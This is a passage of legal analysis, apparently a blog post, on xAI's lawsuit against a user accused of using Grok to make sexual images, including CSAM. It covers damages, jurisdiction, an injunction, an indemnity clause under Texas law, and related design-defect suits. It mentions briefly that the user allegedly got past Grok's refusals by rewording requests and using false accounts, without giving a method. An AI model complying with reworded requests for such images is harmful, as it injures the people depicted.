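Causation is a much bigger problem. When xAI sued, Grok had been in the news for six months over images that many users had made. No known report had connected the defendant with Grok before then. The public apparently learned of his alleged use from xAI's own complaint, and a plaintiff can't easily recover damages for publicity that it created itself.

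### An invented example

Suppose xAI claimed three items of damages, with all figures invented for this example. The first is the 60 hours its employees spent examining the defendant's two accounts and preparing reports, at $80 an hour. The second is $400 for each of his accounts, which xAI calculates by dividing its general moderation budget of $20 million by the 50,000 accounts it suspended that year. The third is $5 million in subscriptions lost during months of bad publicity.

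| Invented item | Amount claimed | Main difficulty | What probably survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time on the two accounts | $4,800 | xAI needs time records, and may have paid the same salaries anyway | Up to $4,800 |
| Share of general moderation costs | $800 | xAI would have spent this money without him | Nothing |
| Lost subscriptions | $5,000,000 | Other users' images and xAI's own decisions also drove customers away | Nothing |

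Staff time is xAI's strongest damages item because xAI can measure it and tie it to the defendant. But if the employees were on fixed salaries and would otherwise have worked on someone else's account, the defendant can argue that he cost xAI nothing extra. Overtime pay or an outside contractor's bill for this investigation would be harder to challenge.

The moderation budget doesn't meet the causation requirement for damages, because xAI needs filters and reviewers as long as it offers Grok to the public and would have spent the same amount if the defendant had never signed up. Dividing the budget by the number of suspended accounts doesn't measure a loss he caused, even though it produces a precise figure.

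xAI may really have lost subscriptions, and it could document the fall from its accounts, but it could not document how much of the fall the user caused. Customers might have left because of the scandal on X, a price rise or a better rival, and hardly any of them could have heard of him. In this example, xAI recovers less than 0.1% of what it claimed.

Proving even a few thousand dollars of staff time might let xAI claim a much larger legal bill, because Texas law lets a plaintiff who wins damages for breach of contract also recover reasonable attorneys' fees. The seller in *Mead* got $2,950 for hers. In *MBM Financial v. Woodlands Operating* (2009), however, the Texas Supreme Court refused fees to a company that had proved a breach but no actual damages. A reader's comment under Techdirt's article quotes what appears to be a paragraph of the complaint, in which xAI asks for its attorneys'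 fees. If xAI qualifies for fees, a judge can still cut any that are out of proportion to the result.

### The $75,000 threshold

xAI almost certainly relies on the rule that lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake, because no report mentions a claim under federal law. The coverage doesn't confirm this. Requesting a declaration doesn't give the court jurisdiction, because the federal law on declarations only adds a remedy in cases the court can already hear.

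The defendant lives in South Carolina, which likely makes him a citizen of that state. A limited liability company such as X.AI LLC counts as a citizen of every state of which its owners are citizens, wherever it is registered or has its office. xAI must therefore trace its ownership upward and show that none of those owners is a citizen of South Carolina, which should be fairly simple now that SpaceX owns it.

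xAI may have more trouble showing that enough money is at stake. When a complaint gives no figure, the federal appeals court for Texas requires the plaintiff to show that the dispute is more likely than not worth over $75,000. The $4,800 in the example is about 6% of that. xAI can also count the value of the ban, the promised legal costs and, if state law allows them, attorneys' fees. The promised costs are probably worth the most, although nobody can yet say how much.

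Judge O'Connor must be satisfied that the dispute is worth more than $75,000 even if nobody raises the issue, because the parties can't give a federal court this kind of jurisdiction by agreeing to it or failing to object. If the dispute is too small, he must dismiss the case, and xAI could start again in a Texas state court. The value is measured at filing, so a final award below $75,000 would not undo the judgment, though the judge could then deny xAI its court costs.

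### Proving the amount and collecting it

Even if the defendant defaulted, xAI would still have to prove the amount of its losses. The judge can set the amount without a hearing if it is a fixed sum or can be easily calculated from documents. For example, a claim for sixty hours of work at $80 an hour would qualify if an employee swore to the hours and the cost. xAI would have to present evidence at a hearing to prove the amount of any "reputational damage".

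In a contested case O'Connor would probably set the figure too, because both sides give up their right to a jury under the June 2025 terms on SpaceXSI's website.

A judgment would also give xAI only the right to collect money, not the money itself. Tech Brew thought it unclear whether the lawsuit "has teeth", and that doubt is reasonable as far as money goes. xAI would have to register a Texas judgment in South Carolina and look for property there. The law protects some of what a debtor owns, including Social Security benefits and part of the value of a home. The coverage doesn't describe the defendant's finances, but he may have legal fees to pay and may face a prison sentence.

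He could also file for bankruptcy, which wipes out most contract debts but not a debt for "willful and malicious injury". xAI's allegation that he acted knowingly might then become useful, but xAI would have to show that he meant to cause harm or at least knew that harm was substantially certain. A deliberate breach might not be enough.

People depicted in the images may have their own claims against him, and a criminal court can order him to pay restitution. If his money is limited, anything xAI collected would leave less for them.

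### What a declaration would add

xAI also wants the court to declare that the defendant broke its terms, as Maruf reported. It would have to prove the same contract and the same breach as for damages, but not a loss. This is the declaration's main attraction for xAI. If the damages claim failed because xAI couldn't prove a loss, a declaration would still give it an official ruling that he broke the rules.

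If xAI won damages, the declaration would add almost nothing, because the court would already have had to find a breach. Federal judges in Texas often dismiss a request for a declaration that only repeats a contract claim. They have considerable discretion to do so because the statute provides that a court "may" declare the parties' rights.

Timing may also be a problem for xAI, because a declaration is meant to settle a live dispute, such as whether a tenant may sublet, before somebody acts on the wrong answer, and the alleged breaches ended in February. xAI can reply that the ruling would still have consequences, because its terms bar users who violate them from using Grok and because the user may owe xAI for future lawsuits. A ruling on those two points would be more useful than a ruling only that he broke the terms last winter.

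A declaration would not order the user to do anything, so he could not be in contempt of court for ignoring it. xAI needs an injunction for an order that is enforceable through contempt.

### The test for a permanent ban

A plaintiff doesn't get an injunction automatically by winning its case. The Supreme Court made this clear in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), after a jury had found that eBay infringed a patent. The appeals court had treated a permanent injunction as the normal result in patent cases. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a plaintiff must show four things:

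1. It has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Legal remedies such as money are inadequate to compensate for that injury.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

Federal courts now apply this test well beyond patent cases. Because an injunction controls future conduct, xAI must also show a real risk that the defendant will use Grok again.

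The alleged conduct is good evidence of that risk, because a man who opened accounts under false identities and kept going after repeated refusals might well come back. But xAI waited almost five months after his last alleged use to sue, and no known report mentions a request for a temporary order in the meantime. He may also be in prison for years, or under bail or probation conditions that limit his computer use.

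The irreparable injury must be to xAI, not to the people in the photographs. Courts often accept damage to reputation as irreparable because it is hard to measure in money. That difficulty weakens xAI's damages claim but helps it argue that money can't repair the harm. Doubts about whether the user could pay damages also support that argument.

The defendant's best reply is that xAI doesn't need a court order to ban him. Under the June 2025 terms, it can close an account without notice if it decides that the user broke the rules. The terms also exclude anyone who violates them and anyone xAI has removed before. SpaceXSI kept both exclusions in April 2026, and its October terms allow it to cut off a user for any reason or none where the law permits. xAI would answer that closing accounts doesn't stop someone who lies about his identity. That answer would be far more convincing if xAI could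 show that he had returned after a ban.

A ban would cause him little hardship, since he could still use other chatbots. The public has an obvious interest in keeping Grok away from someone who has used it to make sexual images of children. A defense lawyer might cite *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. But that was a criminal law covering many websites, whereas xAI is a private company trying to keep one person off its own product.

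If xAI proves the alleged breaches, O'Connor will probably grant some kind of ban. Its wording could be contested, because the federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. The Next Web describes the request as a permanent bar from the platform. The paragraph in the reader's comment is narrower and would stop the defendant from "creating additional accounts or further circumventing Plaintiff's safeguards".

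A ban on opening accounts is clear and easy to obey. A ban on circumventing safeguards is vaguer, since the defendant would have to guess which rewordings count as circumvention. A ban on all use of Grok would be the broadest, because people can also reach it inside X and, where xAI allows it, without logging in. The defendant might also use Grok unknowingly through an outside app, since Quartz mentions a separate lawsuit over one that licensed xAI's technology.

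### What contempt would add

Someone who knowingly disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court. A judge can fine him, make him compensate the plaintiff or jail him until he complies, and can also punish him for past violations. If the user returned to Grok despite an injunction, xAI could go back to the same court instead of bringing a new lawsuit and proving a contract, a breach and a loss again. It would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the user knew of the order and broke it. He would be in contempt even if he had used Grok for something harmless.

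The threat of contempt probably adds little deterrence against making CSAM, because making it is already a serious crime. The threat would matter more for conduct that may not be criminal, such as privately making sexual images of adults or opening an account under another name.

The order would not help xAI find him. If he registered under a false name, xAI would have to recognize him from a payment card, device, IP address or photograph he had uploaded before, and then prove that the person using the account was the man named in the order.

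## Making the defendant pay for lawsuits against xAI

xAI also wants the defendant to cover its costs if people depicted in the images sue the company. It relies on an indemnity, a promise by one party to bear the cost of claims that others bring against the other party. The sums could be far larger than xAI's ordinary damages, since defending one serious lawsuit can cost more than investigating hundreds of accounts. But under Texas law the promise probably doesn't cover the claims that people are most likely to bring, which accuse xAI of its own failures in designing Grok.

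### What the promise includes

The complaint quotes a clause in which the user agrees to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" xAI. The duty to defend begins once someone sues xAI over what the user did. He must then provide or pay for xAI's lawyers while the case is running, even if the case later fails. The duty to indemnify applies at the end of the case and requires him to cover a judgment against xAI or a reasonable settlement. If he never provided a defense and xAI paid its own lawyers, xAI can ask him to repay their fees.

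Engadget describes xAI as seeking the expenses of defending itself, which suggests that the company mainly wants repayment. That would make sense, because xAI probably wouldn't want a man facing criminal charges to choose its lawyers. If someone depicted in an image sued both him and xAI, each would also gain by blaming the other.

xAI asserts in its complaint that the defendant's conduct "directly triggered this indemnity obligation". But Texas courts generally read an indemnity as covering claims by third parties, so his conduct usually isn't enough unless a third party has also made a claim. For the same reason, xAI probably can't use the clause to recover what it spent examining his accounts.

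The indemnity is also very one-sided. SpaceXSI's June 2025 terms limit what xAI can owe a user to $100 or what he paid, whichever is more, but don't limit what he can owe xAI. The defendant could argue that this is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, but Texas courts make that hard to prove. SpaceXSI's April 2026 terms exempt consumers in Europe from the indemnity.

### Where the quoted clause comes from

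xAI attributes the clause to its Terms of Service, but the wording that Techdirt reproduces from the complaint doesn't match any of six versions of the consumer terms dated between January 2025 and October 2026.

| Wording | What the user must cover | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| January, February and April 2025 | Costs from any of seven causes, including his use of Grok, his violation of other people's rights and his willful misconduct | Before June 9, 2025 |
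| June 2025, April 2026 and October 2026 | Costs from his use of Grok and its output, from his input or from any violation of the terms | From June 2025 until early November, and again from April 2026 |
| Complaint's quotation | Costs from his use of Grok, his content, his violation of the terms or the law, or outsiders' resulting claims, such as for violation of privacy | Unknown |

The June 2025 and April 2026 clauses are identical, and SpaceXSI changed only the company's name in October. Of the known versions, only the one from early November 2025 could contain the quoted clause and cover the alleged use. If so, xAI would have had to rewrite the indemnity in November and restore the old wording in April. That is possible but unlikely, and Zhu's list of the main legal changes in the November version doesn't mention the indemnity.

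The source is also unlikely to be a version from just before the lawsuit. ConductAtlas has captured two versions of the terms and detected the latest change in October, so the April text was probably still in force when xAI sued in July.

The wording of the quoted clause suggests that it came from a document other than xAI's consumer terms. The clause covers "Services" and "Outputs", whereas the consumer terms define a single "Service" and a single "Output". It also lists "User Content or Outputs" separately, although the June 2025 terms define user content to include output. Older versions of the terms don't match either, because they used "Content" instead of "User Content". xAI's August 2026 Acceptable Use Policy contains no indemnity. xAI's lawyers may have copied the clause from a contract for another product, from a draft or from a version that few people noticed.

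xAI can enforce only a promise that the defendant made. If xAI quoted the wrong clause, it could ask to amend the complaint. If it attached the real terms and they contradict the quotation, the court would normally follow the attached terms, even if the defendant defaulted.

### The Texas limits

Companies often ask contractors and customers to bear the cost of accidents. Texas courts allow this, but they are wary of clauses that make one party pay for the other's carelessness, because few people expect to cover someone else's mistakes.

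In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction Co.* (1987), a construction worker sued the site's owner, Ethyl, for negligence, and Ethyl asked the worker's employer to pay. Their contract covered losses from the employer's work but mentioned only the employer's own negligence. The Texas Supreme Court refused to make the employer pay for Ethyl's negligence. It adopted the express negligence rule, which requires a party that wants protection from its own negligence to say so specifically in the contract. Courts had previously spent years interpreting what broad clauses implied.

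A few words can satisfy this test. In *Atlantic Richfield v. Petroleum Personnel* (1989), the same court enforced an indemnity clause that expressly included "any negligent act or omission" of the company it protected.

The clause must also be easy to notice. In *Dresser Industries v. Page Petroleum* (1993), an oil company had signed work orders with the relevant terms on the back, in the same type as the surrounding text. The court held that such a clause must be conspicuous enough to attract a reasonable person's attention, for example through capital letters, a contrasting color or larger type. A company can avoid this requirement by proving that the other party actually knew of the clause.

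Two 1994 decisions blocked likely ways of avoiding the rule. In *Houston Lighting & Power v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway*, the court applied it to strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm even if it wasn't careless, as in many claims over defective products. A clause that mentions only negligence therefore doesn't cover strict liability claims.

In *Fisk Electric v. Constructors & Associates*, a subcontractor's employee sued the general contractor for negligence, and the contractor wanted the subcontractor to pay its legal fees. The contractor argued that the express negligence rule shouldn't apply because nobody had found it negligent. The court held that if an indemnity doesn't cover a negligence claim, it doesn't cover the cost of defending that claim either, whether or not the claim is true, so a company can't collect its fees by winning the underlying case.

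### Both wordings under those rules

Neither the quoted clause nor the June 2025 clause mentions xAI's negligence or strict liability. Both cover "any and all claims" connected with the user's conduct, and the quoted clause extends to anything "in any way related to" it. Texas courts after *Ethyl* have found this sort of broad language insufficient. The June clause's opening words, "To the fullest extent permitted by law", don't help xAI, because the law permits a company to be protected from its own negligence or strict liability only if it asks for that protection expressly.

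xAI knew how to mention negligence when it wanted to. The section limiting xAI's own liability in SpaceXSI's April 2025 terms covers claims based on "negligence, strict liability, or any other basis", and the indemnity just above it mentions neither. The October 2026 terms show the same contrast.

xAI's claim that the clause is "clear and conspicuous" is also doubtful if the June wording applies. That clause has its own heading, which helps xAI a little. But its text is in ordinary type between two sections mostly in capitals, so a reader's eye would more likely land on its neighbors. If the defendant had read the clause, this wouldn't matter, but xAI would have to prove that he had.

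These limits apply only when a company wants protection from its own negligence or strict liability, so xAI can still use an otherwise valid clause for a claim based only on what the user did. But few people would sue xAI on that basis alone. A company isn't normally liable for its customers' wrongs just because they are customers, so a lawyer suing xAI would almost always allege that xAI did something wrong too.

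xAI would have its best chance of recovering its costs from the user if it were sued as legally responsible for an image because its user made it, with no accusation that Grok was defective or that xAI was careless. A privacy or publicity claim might take that form. Even then, accusations that xAI acted knowingly would weaken its case for recovery, since courts are usually reluctant to let a company pass on the cost of its own deliberate wrongdoing.

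The court in *Fisk* called the express negligence rule a rule of contract interpretation. If the defendant defaults, he therefore wouldn't be admitting that xAI reads the contract correctly, and Judge O'Connor could still refuse to apply the indemnity to negligence claims.

### An invented example

Suppose a person sues xAI over images that a user made, and wins on two claims. The first rests entirely on the user's acts, and the court awards $200,000 for it. The second is that xAI negligently designed Grok, which caused a separate loss of $1 million. xAI's lawyers record their work on each claim separately, and charge $100,000 for the first and $500,000 for the second. Assume that the user accepted the terms and that his indemnity is otherwise valid.

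| Invented cost to xAI | Amount | Must the user pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Award based on the user's acts | $200,000 | Probably |
| Legal fees for that claim | $100,000 | Probably, if reasonable |
| Award for negligent design | $1,000,000 | No, under *Ethyl* |
| Legal fees for the design claim | $500,000 | No, under *Fisk* |

xAI has spent $1.8 million and can recover $300,000, or about 17%. The result is the same under the quoted clause and the June clause.

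If xAI had defeated the design claim, it would have avoided the $1 million award but still couldn't have recovered the $500,000 in fees. If its clause had expressly and conspicuously covered its own negligence, xAI might have recovered the whole $1.8 million.

Real bills are harder to divide. A lawyer who spends a day questioning the user under oath is probably working on both claims. xAI would have to show how much of that day went to the claim the indemnity covers, or persuade the judge that this claim would have required the work anyway.

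xAI and the user may also share the blame for a single injury. In *Ethyl*, the court refused to read an ordinary indemnity as making the employer pay its percentage of a shared loss. A contract must say so expressly to have that effect. Even if the indemnity fails, xAI may not have to pay the user's share. In Texas negligence cases, a defendant that bears half the blame or less generally pays only its own percentage, although a court in another state might divide the loss differently.

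### When a court could decide the claim

A federal court can decide only real disputes and cannot give advice about ones that may never arise. Judges call a dispute "ripe" when it is definite enough to decide. Ripeness limits the court's power, so O'Connor must consider it even if the defendant defaults.

If no lawsuit over the defendant's images is pending, a general fear that someone will sue is not enough for a ruling. O'Connor wouldn't know who was suing, whether the claim was about the user's acts or xAI's design, or how much money was involved, and under Texas law, whether the user must pay depends on those points. The federal appeals court for Texas recognized in *Orix Credit Alliance v. Wolfe* (2000) that a threat of a lawsuit can be enough if it is specific and concrete. A lawyer's letter stating a claim and a deadline would be much better evidence of such a threat than the existence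 of photographs.

If a suit against xAI is pending, the judge can usually rule on the duty to defend by comparing the accusations in that suit with the indemnity clause, without deciding whether the accusations are true. xAI could then also ask for the reasonable fees it had already paid on a covered claim.

A judge normally can't rule on the duty to pay a judgment until the other court has decided who is liable and why. The Texas Supreme Court set out an exception in an insurance case, *Farmers Texas County Mutual v. Griffin* (1997). A judge can rule early that there is no duty to pay if the reason for refusing a defense also rules out any later payment. If someone sued xAI only for negligent design, that exception could help the defendant by letting O'Connor rule at once that the clause covered neither the fees nor any judgment on that claim.

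xAI may want a declaration now that the defendant owes an indemnity, with the amount to follow. But a declaration that he must pay "if anyone sues" would leave the hardest question open, because the clause may cover one claim and not another. O'Connor could sensibly dismiss this part of the case without prejudice, which would let xAI bring it again once there was a definite claim.

Masnick thought it unclear what xAI hoped to gain from the indemnity beyond appearing to take a stand. The indemnity may also help xAI reach the $75,000 threshold or deter other users by threatening them with unlimited costs, but neither effect would make an unripe claim ready for a court to decide.

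### What the lawsuits against xAI allege

The main class actions against xAI are in California, where lawyers are asking to represent many people with similar claims at once. The kinds of claim in these lawsuits show how little of xAI's legal bill an indemnity from a user might cover. None of the lawsuits is evidence that a particular plaintiff has any connection with the user xAI is suing.

A January 23, 2026 suit accuses xAI of failing to add safeguards that would have prevented thousands of sexual deepfakes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), the complaint alleges that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and chose to "capitalize" on demand for humiliating images. Because the suit is about xAI's own decisions, xAI's indemnity would have to cover those decisions expressly in Texas.

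The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed another class action in March on behalf of three people whose real photographs had allegedly been turned into CSAM. The complaint alleges that xAI knowingly designed, marketed and profited from its image generator while refusing to adopt industry-standard protections. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers added two more plaintiffs and also sued a second company, Stability AI, according to Michigan Public (2026). They also added accusations about how xAI reports to the authorities, which is conduct no user could have caused.

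Part of the March suit concerns apps by other companies that licensed xAI's technology. Someone who used Grok only through such an app may never have agreed to xAI's consumer terms. For images made that way, xAI would have to rely on its contract with the app's owner.

A later proposed class action concerns conduct that users control even less. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports the allegation that xAI further trains Grok on abusive images that Grok itself has generated. If that were true, one user's image could contribute to harm long after he had stopped using Grok, but xAI would have decided to train on it.

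Ashley St. Clair's New York suit raises similar questions about design. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* discusses it as part of the emerging law on whether AI makers are liable for deepfakes. The basic question in a design case is whether a reasonable change to the product would have prevented the harm. Plaintiffs can point to changes such as blocking sexual edits of real people, checking uploaded photographs, or continuing to refuse when a user rewords a request.

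The standard differs by state. In Texas, the plaintiff usually has to prove that a safer design was available and practical. In California, the plaintiff can instead show that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, which would be awkward for xAI to argue about a tool that digitally undressed strangers.

Another dispute is whether an AI system is a "product" at all, since this area of law developed around physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, at least where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. Other judges don't have to follow that ruling, but it makes the theory harder to dismiss as novel.

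If plaintiffs win on negligence or strict liability for a defective design, the Texas rules would probably prevent xAI from passing the award or its legal fees on to users. If they win by proving that xAI acted knowingly, xAI would have an even weaker case for making someone else pay. An indemnity would help xAI most with the part of a lawsuit that concerned only one user's acts, which is probably the smallest part.

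### Grok as a "neutral tool"

xAI's description of Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control", which Tech Brew quoted, rests on a familiar idea. A person can use a camera or a photo editor to commit a crime, and few people would blame the manufacturer. On this view, Grok merely carried out the defendant's decisions.

xAI doesn't need this argument to prove a breach of contract. It may have other courts in mind, because "neutral tools" is a familiar phrase in disputes over Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from many claims over content that someone else provided. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped to create or develop.

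The federal appeals court for the western states explained the difference in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A site for finding roommates required users to answer questions about matters such as sex and sexual orientation, and used the answers to match people. The court held that the site had helped to develop that allegedly discriminatory content. But the site kept its protection for what users wrote in an open comment box, because providing neutral tools did not make it responsible for their words.

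Grok's prompt box resembles the comment box, and xAI can argue that a user's request is what makes an image unlawful. The comparison is much weaker for the image itself. A commenter writes the words that others read, but Grok generates the sexual content that wasn't in the original photograph, which makes it hard to call that content entirely "someone else's". Courts have had little chance to settle how Section 230 applies to generated images, so xAI's argument could still succeed.

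The plaintiffs reply that Grok isn't neutral because xAI shaped its output through its training, filters and "spicy" mode. On that view, sexual output was an intended part of the product.

Even a neutral product can have a defective design. Makers are generally expected to consider foreseeable misuse, and xAI clearly foresaw this misuse, since its policy already banned it when the alleged use began. xAI could answer that a user's deliberate crime broke the link between its design and the harm. That argument is weaker when thousands of people can do much the same thing with ordinary requests than when the crime is unusual or requires great skill.

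A jury could also blame both the user and xAI. The Next Web noted that xAI was on the other side of the same argument in several courts, including the High Court in London. The contract claim alone can't settle who is responsible, because O'Connor could find a breach without deciding whether Grok's design was reasonable.

### How xAI's proof could help its opponents

xAI may have to prove facts to win in Texas that it would rather not discuss in California. Its complaint alleges that a user turned ordinary photographs into CSAM with Grok. A company's formal statement in one case usually doesn't bind it in another, but its opponents can offer it as evidence. xAI would struggle to deny in other cases that Grok could produce such material during the alleged period.

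The logs of refused and successful requests could be more damaging. A long series of elaborately disguised requests would support xAI's account of a determined wrongdoer. But if the user got past a single refusal with a small change of wording, plaintiffs could cite this as a clear example of weak design. They could also use evidence that xAI's automatic alerts flagged the accounts weeks before the company acted.

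xAI's enforcement figures have a similar double effect. It cites its suspensions and its reports to NCMEC as proof that it polices Grok. Plaintiffs can cite the same numbers as proof that it knew misuse was common. That knowledge wouldn't by itself make the design defective, since a careful company also finds and reports abuse, but it would make the misuse hard to call unforeseeable.

A settlement would create another conflict. Under Texas law, a company that settles a claim and then seeks an indemnity generally has to show that it faced potential liability and that the amount was reasonable. After arguing in a lawsuit by someone depicted in an image that Grok was only a tool, xAI would have to tell O'Connor that the person's case was serious enough to justify paying.

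xAI can limit some of these risks. It can ask for a protective order, which restricts who may see confidential evidence. A finding that the defendant deliberately defeated the safeguards might also help it persuade other judges, though people who weren't parties to the Texas case could still dispute that finding.

If the defendant defaults, xAI may never have to produce most of its records in Texas. The plaintiffs in the other suits can still request relevant records directly from xAI, and they can use its complaint to help decide what to ask for.
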